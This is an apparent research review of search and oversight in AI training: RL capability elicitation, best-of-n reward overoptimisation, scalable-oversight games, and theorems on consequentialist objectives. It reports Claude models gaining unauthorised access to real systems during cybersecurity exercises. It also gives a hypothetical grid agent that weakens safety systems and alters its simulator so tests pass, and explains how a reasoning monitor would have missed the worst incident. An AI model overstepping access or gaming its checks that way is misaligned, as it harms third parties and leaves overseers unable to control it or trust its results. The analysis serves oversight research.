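*o1 is a bad idea*, a post about OpenAI's similar model, argues that this kind of training makes language models less safe because developers have to specify their values more exactly and the written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer. A careful developer who avoided such training would lose more if it creates new abilities than if it mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

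Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem on 10 per cent of attempts and another on 1 per cent. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 5.5 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second. Now suppose reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent and lowers the rate on the second to zero. The average for a single attempt rises to 45 per cent, but the model can no longer solve the second problem however often it tries.

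Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, the score on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. The pretrained model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model solved.

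One objection to Yue and colleagues' result is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the pretrained model reached the right answer on 25 such problems and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. Lucky guesses may therefore exaggerate the result in mathematics, but they don't explain all of it.

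### Why training sometimes finds new solutions

Part of the explanation may be that developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes this as maximising

E[R(y)] − β KL(q ‖ p₀),

where R(y) is the reward for an answer y, p₀ is the original model, q is the trained model, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A larger β keeps them closer together. The best possible q multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(R(y)/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

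Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. If the original model answered correctly once in a thousand attempts, the trained model will answer correctly about 96 per cent of the time. If the original model answered correctly only once in a trillion attempts, the trained model will still almost never answer correctly.

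But Yue and colleagues left this limit out of their own training runs, and the models still lost the ability to solve some problems. A simpler difficulty is that training can reward only the answers it samples. Their runs sampled eight answers to each problem at a time, so a solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing among them. Meanwhile, training keeps making the answers that already succeed more likely.

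In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested three small language models on tasks that required combining simple operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably but didn't learn to combine them, because they never produced a complete solution for reinforcement learning to reward. When Qu first trained them to imitate a modest number of worked combinations, search became possible and reinforcement learning led to large improvements.

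Other ways of training can also produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary training slightly lowered, on average, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts compared with the pretrained model, but a curriculum raised it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that updating the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised this share on difficult benchmarks, while updates from easier problems could reduce it.

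*KARL* (2026) gives similar evidence for agents that look up information over many steps. The best result from a set of attempts improved with each round of training, whatever the number of attempts. The researchers trained the model only on questions it sometimes solved. Afterwards it also solved some questions it had never solved before, so it must have learned something that carried over from the questions it trained on.

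These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can create abilities, but in many ordinary runs it mostly makes existing ones more reliable, and it may remove some rare ones. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly concludes that the result depends on the original model, the task and the length of training. Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than those at the leading companies, which have far more compute for finding rare solutions.

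More search during training can also reduce what a model can find by searching when it is used. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training does harm on problems where the model can find the correct answer but more often gives a wrong one. Repeated attempts help most on these problems, so a developer who plans to run thousands of attempts may want a different model than a developer who needs an answer on the first try.

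A careful developer could skip reinforcement learning, sample 256 answers from the pretrained model and choose the best. That is still consequentialist search, but it can make harmful answers at most 256 times as common. If one answer in a million is harmful, the chance of choosing one is at most about one in 3,900. With β at 0.1, reinforcement learning could make the chance about one in 45 if the harmful answer earns the full reward. But the safer method takes 256 times as much computation for every question, and it works only if the developer can recognise the best answer.

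### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a very large search of this kind to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it.

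OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the search worked. The company asked some groups of agents to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result.

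OpenAI's staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They used a coding system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, having written about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

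This is strong evidence that search while a model is in use can add a great deal to a capable model. But we can't tell how much of the result came from the search and how much from the model, because OpenAI didn't report what one agent could have done alone or how well 10,000 agents running a weaker model would have done. The model was much stronger than OpenAI's public ones, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version during the work. Staff also directed the search by choosing which results to share and where to send more agents.

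The source of the ideas is also in dispute. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting a method that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. If the agents did use that work, the search contributed less.

None of this affects whether the proof is correct. Another OpenAI model spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the proof passed. A proof that passes is valid however it was found, even if a system with bad intentions produced it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they have in mind, but that is much easier than following a 166-page paper.

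A careful developer can therefore search much harder for proofs than for lamp plans, which have no such test. But checking a proof doesn't reveal what the agents did while looking for it. OpenAI monitored its agents and isolated them during the search.

### Who has to run the search first

Distillation can give a system many of the benefits of a search it never runs. Yue and colleagues compared a pretrained seven-billion-parameter model with a version of it trained on R1's written reasoning. The distilled version solved more problems at every number of attempts they tested, so it had gained abilities that its counterpart had not gained from ordinary reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to make R1, just as Stockfish had searched to produce the chess ratings.

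A careful developer could let a careless rival do the searching and train on the results. This is harmless in chess. But if the lamp firm trained a planner on its rival's most successful plans, the planner would also learn any bribery or sabotage that had made them succeed, except where the managers recognised it and removed the plan. The firm would also need access to the rival's plans.

The firm could instead run the search itself, in isolation, and check the results before training on them. If it needed 10,000 good plans as examples, its managers would take almost ten years to read them all at 20 a week, so they would need AI helpers or could check only a sample. Once the new planner had learned from the examples, the firm could use it every day without running the original search again. The search would still be dangerous, but the firm would face those dangers before anyone had acted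 on a plan, and with more time to look for problems.

Distillation works best when new problems resemble ones a search has already solved. Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong player to learn from and is unlikely to produce a much better one. This makes the method safer, since it probably won't introduce powerful abilities nobody has seen, but it also limits what a developer can gain. To go further, someone has to search again with the new network, as AlphaGo Zero did throughout its training and as iterated amplification would do in stages. For a problem like Navier–Stokes, there was no earlier solution to distil.

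## What stronger search does to an imperfect overseer

If overseers are to choose among the results of a search as powerful as an unaligned rival's, their judgement has to stay reliable as those results become stranger and more persuasive. Researchers have measured how that judgement fails, starting with a very simple kind of search.

### The best of n

The careful lamp firm could have its system write *n* plans, have an overseer score each one, and carry out the plan with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling. A larger *n* makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent plan, but also more likely to contain a poor plan that the overseer badly overrates.

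To describe how hard such a search is, researchers use KL, which measures how far the search moves a system from its original behaviour. For best-of-n,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from how selection changes each plan's chances. If a plan outscores a fraction *u* of all the plans the system might write, picking the best of *n* makes that plan n × u^(n−1) times as likely to be chosen. When *n* is 16, the best-scoring plan becomes 16 times as likely, and the median plan becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this factor over the plans that are chosen.

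The distance is about 1.84 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the best of 16, 5.91 for the best of 1,000, and 15.1 for the best of the careless firm's ten million plans. Each tenfold increase in the number of plans adds only about 2.3 nats.

### Where true quality peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as this distance grows. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of a person. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. The researchers then searched for answers that a small model scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

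At first both scores rose. Then the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which is called overoptimisation. If *d* is the square root of the KL distance, the gold score for best-of-n followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is how fast quality rises at the start, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors lower it. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. At twice that distance, the search does no better than picking an answer at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

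Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for the overseer of the lamp plans. The winning plan's true quality peaks at 1.25 standard deviations above a typical plan's, when the firm considers about 1,400 plans. If the firm considers ten million, the winner is only about 0.86 standard deviations better than a typical plan, roughly what the firm would get by considering eight.

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, a small reward model scored "a sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored "a tornado" highest, well above the sponge, though the gold model scored the tornado much lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, the small model's top answer was "a pothole", which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. So quality doesn't fall smoothly on every question, and the curve is an average over many.

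Random error alone would not cause the fall. If the overseer's errors follow a bell curve and vary as much as true quality does, half of every apparent gain is real. The plan it picked from ten million would then be about 3.7 standard deviations better than typical, compared with 5.3 if it made no errors, and more search would always help a little. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the search reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

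The careless firm can also overoptimise if its predictions of market share are imperfect, but it can correct them by looking at next month's sales. The careful firm has no such measure of whether its managers would accept a plan they fully understood.

### A larger overseer and a larger system

Larger reward models made β smaller and raised the peak. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, search improved them less because they started out better. The larger model did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

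That is mildly encouraging, since a more capable system did not automatically need a better overseer. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of system. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

For reinforcement learning, the curve was

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

which peaks later and falls more gently. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its original behaviour to get the same improvement, so the two curves can't be compared by distance. At equal scores from the small reward model the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early.

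Some newer methods train the system directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them well. A system can therefore overoptimise even without a separate reward model for a search to exploit.

### Stopping the decline

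Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out why best-of-n eventually does harm and designed a method that avoids it. Suppose true quality and the overseer's scores both run from 0 to 1, and let ε² be the average squared error of the scores on the system's ordinary answers. Leaving out constants, the quality lost compared with an excellent way of answering is at most

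C log(1/ε)/n + √(n ε²).

C is large when the original system rarely produces excellent answers. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, because a bigger batch is more likely to contain an excellent answer. The second term grows, and Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n loses about that much in some cases.

An overseer can look almost perfect and still have this problem. Suppose it scores every lamp plan correctly except for one in a million, which is worthless but gets full marks. Its average squared error is only 0.000001, but a search through ten million plans will almost certainly choose a worthless one.

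Huang and colleagues' method, *InferenceTimePessimism*, does not simply take the top answer. It uses a batch of samples to set a threshold λ, and then accepts answers at random, with chances proportional to

max(0, (score − λ)/τ),

where a larger τ makes the method more cautious. No answer can become more than about 1/τ times as likely as it was originally, which is the same kind of limit that Taylor's quantilizers set.

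The method's guarantee doesn't get worse as the firm samples more. Huang and colleagues also proved that no method limited to sampling answers and looking up their scores and probabilities can have a better guarantee, up to a constant factor. But to choose the ideal τ, a developer has to know how large the overseer's errors are and how rare excellent answers are, and developers often know neither.

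The experiments tested both methods with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on school mathematics questions, compared with the language model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 answers | *InferenceTimePessimism* |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
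| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The cautious method prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Changing the reward model mattered far more than changing the method. The reward models came from different developers, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because it uses the best τ for each test but does not adjust the number of answers for best-of-n. Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant.

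A method like this makes a hard search less dangerous for the careful firm, but the firm doesn't get the full benefit of the search. Quality stops falling because the method stops pursuing higher scores beyond a certain point. A rival with a more accurate measure of what it wants can keep pursuing higher scores.

### How much an overseer has to learn

If the overseer's errors limit useful search, the firm will want to know how quickly more human judgement reduces them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied an overseer that learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. They proved that the average gain in true quality is at most

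σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL distance the search may cover, and *p* is the chance that an answer from the comparisons is also a possible answer to the new question. Once K is larger than the term with *M*, more search can't raise this limit, and only more comparisons can.

Suppose the lamp managers read 20 plans a week and compare them in ten pairs, and every plan they read remains relevant. After a year they have made 520 comparisons and can gain at most about 3.7 standard deviations. To have any chance of matching the 5.3 standard deviations gained by a rival who measures perfectly, they need about 630,000 comparisons, which would take them 1,200 years. They would therefore need AI helpers to do most of the comparing, as in iterated amplification.

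The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, so Aouad and colleagues also ran an experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human, and smaller ones were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each small model, the researchers searched through up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest true quality reached.

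The peak grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), as the theory predicts. Raising *M* from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log *M*) by only 1.4. The pattern was much the same with added noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons. The results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root, but for the smallest reward model, √(log *M*) was hard to distinguish from log *M*.

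These limits apply to overseers that learn only from comparisons. Christiano also wants his overseer to look inside the system, where an overseer with ascription universality would get much of its information. Nobody has measured a similar curve for such an overseer.

### Weaker overseers against stronger systems

A search for plans that win approval can act like an opponent, because it keeps whatever gets past the overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied oversight as a contest between two language models. The Houdini tries to get away with something, and the Guard tries to stop it. The researchers paired many models of different strengths in four games and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. They then compared these with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a rough measure of general ability based on people's votes for the better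 of two answers.

They used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer in general ability. In an ordinary Elo contest, a player 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player secretly working against them | 13.5% |
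| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor notices that a program contains a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, as in iterated amplification. Success generally became less likely as the capability gap grew.

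Every step of such a climb has to succeed, so extra steps help only if the game favours the Guard. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. If the Houdini is 400 points stronger, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Splitting it into two steps of 200 points gives each a 24 per cent chance, and both succeed about 6 per cent of the time. If the rules instead give the Guard a 400-point advantage, the single step succeeds half the time, and the two smaller steps both succeed about 58 per cent of the time. Christiano's argument that developers can always use a slightly weaker aligned system as an overseer therefore depends on a form of oversight that is easier for the overseer than for the system it oversees.

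In two of the games, Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with general ability while Houdinis hardly changed. In Mafia, both improved, but Guards improved faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because Houdinis improved much faster than Guards. But stronger Houdinis did better there mainly because their altered programs worked more often, and the faults in working programs were no harder to spot.

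All of this evidence comes from fairly simple games in which the researchers told a model to be deceptive. A model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently, and escaping from a real company would be much harder than escaping from a simulated one.

The contests also compared models of different ability, not searches of different sizes. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a way to think about search size. On a rating scale for a single task, taking the best of ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points. This is because whoever draws ten times as many random numbers has ten chances in eleven of drawing the highest, which is also how Christiano explained Jones's results in Hex. If finding a trick and catching it worked like such a draw, the careful firm would need ten times as many checks whenever its search became ten times as large. These points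 measure skill at one task, so they don't translate into the gaps in general ability that Engels and colleagues used.

### When the objective is fixed in advance

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when the system becomes extremely capable and the overseer's standard stays the same. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. A designer chooses such an objective, and the agent then learns how its environment works and takes whichever course of action scores best.

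They defined an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below some threshold between the value of acting at random and the value of a superintelligence pursuing a random goal. A robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, which is probably far worse for people.

Their main theorem gives the least information an objective must contain about what the designer wants if the agent is to stay above the threshold. In bits, it is

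I ≥ (1/p) × D.

D is roughly the threshold multiplied by the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The other factor, *p*, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank about 1/*p* safe alternatives for at least one of them to be available.

How demanding this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where good outcomes score 1 and pursuing a random goal scores about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If the most achievable outcome is possible one time in a million, the objective needs at least four million bits, or half a megabyte, which the lamp managers could easily write down. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a safe objective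 might need millions or billions of such outcomes. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an overseer who learns that one bribe is unacceptable learns nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because an entire group may be no more achievable than any one of its members. Their argument seems doubtful for broad groups. There is nearly always some honest way to sell lamps, even if each particular way is usually impossible. If an overseer can learn to recognise honest plans in general, it may need far less information than the theorem suggests.

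Their coding example still illustrates the danger well. An agent manages the software for an electricity grid, and its objective depends on the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent makes the safety systems less sensitive. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many others to list, as Yudkowsky argued about X-and-only-X.

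A third theorem is that limiting the agent can make even a crude objective useful. If the agent has to stay close to harmless, uninformed behaviour, some level of optimisation, paired with some objective that contains very little information, will do better than that behaviour. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. It resembles the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves, but a developer can't use the theorem to find the right level or predict how large the benefit will be. Nor does it guarantee that a careful developer will match a rival who sets no limit.

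The results support the pessimists' claim that hard search is dangerous, but only if the objective is fixed and scores only outcomes. Christiano's overseers don't meet that condition, because they keep judging the system as it learns and take its reasons into account. The theorems don't cover MONA either, because its overseer approves actions before seeing where they lead. Marklund and colleagues propose continual feedback as a possible remedy but leave open when it would work.

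### A task pursued too far

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents gives a real example of AI systems pushing too hard at a task. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to complete the exercise. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide the models' actions.

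In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, so the incidents are not direct evidence of overoptimisation. They do show a weakness in one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards. It would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

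### Overseers that keep up with the search

An overseer doesn't have to be perfect if it improves fast enough. On Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n, true quality rises as long as β is below α/(2d). With α at 1, β must be below about 0.21 for a search through 1,000 plans and below about 0.13 for a search through ten million, so the overseer's β has to fall by a little over a third while the search grows ten-thousandfold. In the experiments, β fell roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, so a developer might manage this by enlarging the overseer along with the search. Enlarging the overseer would no longer be enough if the system learned to mislead it on purpose.

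Developers can also update the overseer as the search proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer divided reinforcement learning into *k* equal rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one. If α and β stayed the same and the distances simply added up, the final quality would rise by

β d log k.

At a given distance, ten rounds would therefore recover about 2.3βd of what a fixed reward model loses. The gain can't keep growing with more rounds, because the formula for the curve must fail when each round becomes very short. Fresh judgements also can't correct mistakes that the people supplying them will always make, such as if the managers never recognise a certain kind of bribe.

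Exact checking avoids most of these difficulties, though few valuable tasks allow it throughout. When the overseer makes no errors, the harmful term in Huang and colleagues' formula disappears, and a larger batch can only help. This is why OpenAI could run 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem without worrying that they would find a persuasive but false proof.

The most useful evidence about plans that nobody can check exactly would come from repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with people and AI helpers as the overseer. Researchers could plant hidden faults in some plans, let increasingly strong systems search for plans that reviewers approve, and count how many faulty ones get selected. If the number stayed low as the systems grew stronger and searched more, that would directly support Christiano's hope. If it rose even when the reviewers' helpers improved as fast as the searching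 systems, the careful firm would have to stop its search earlier than its rival.
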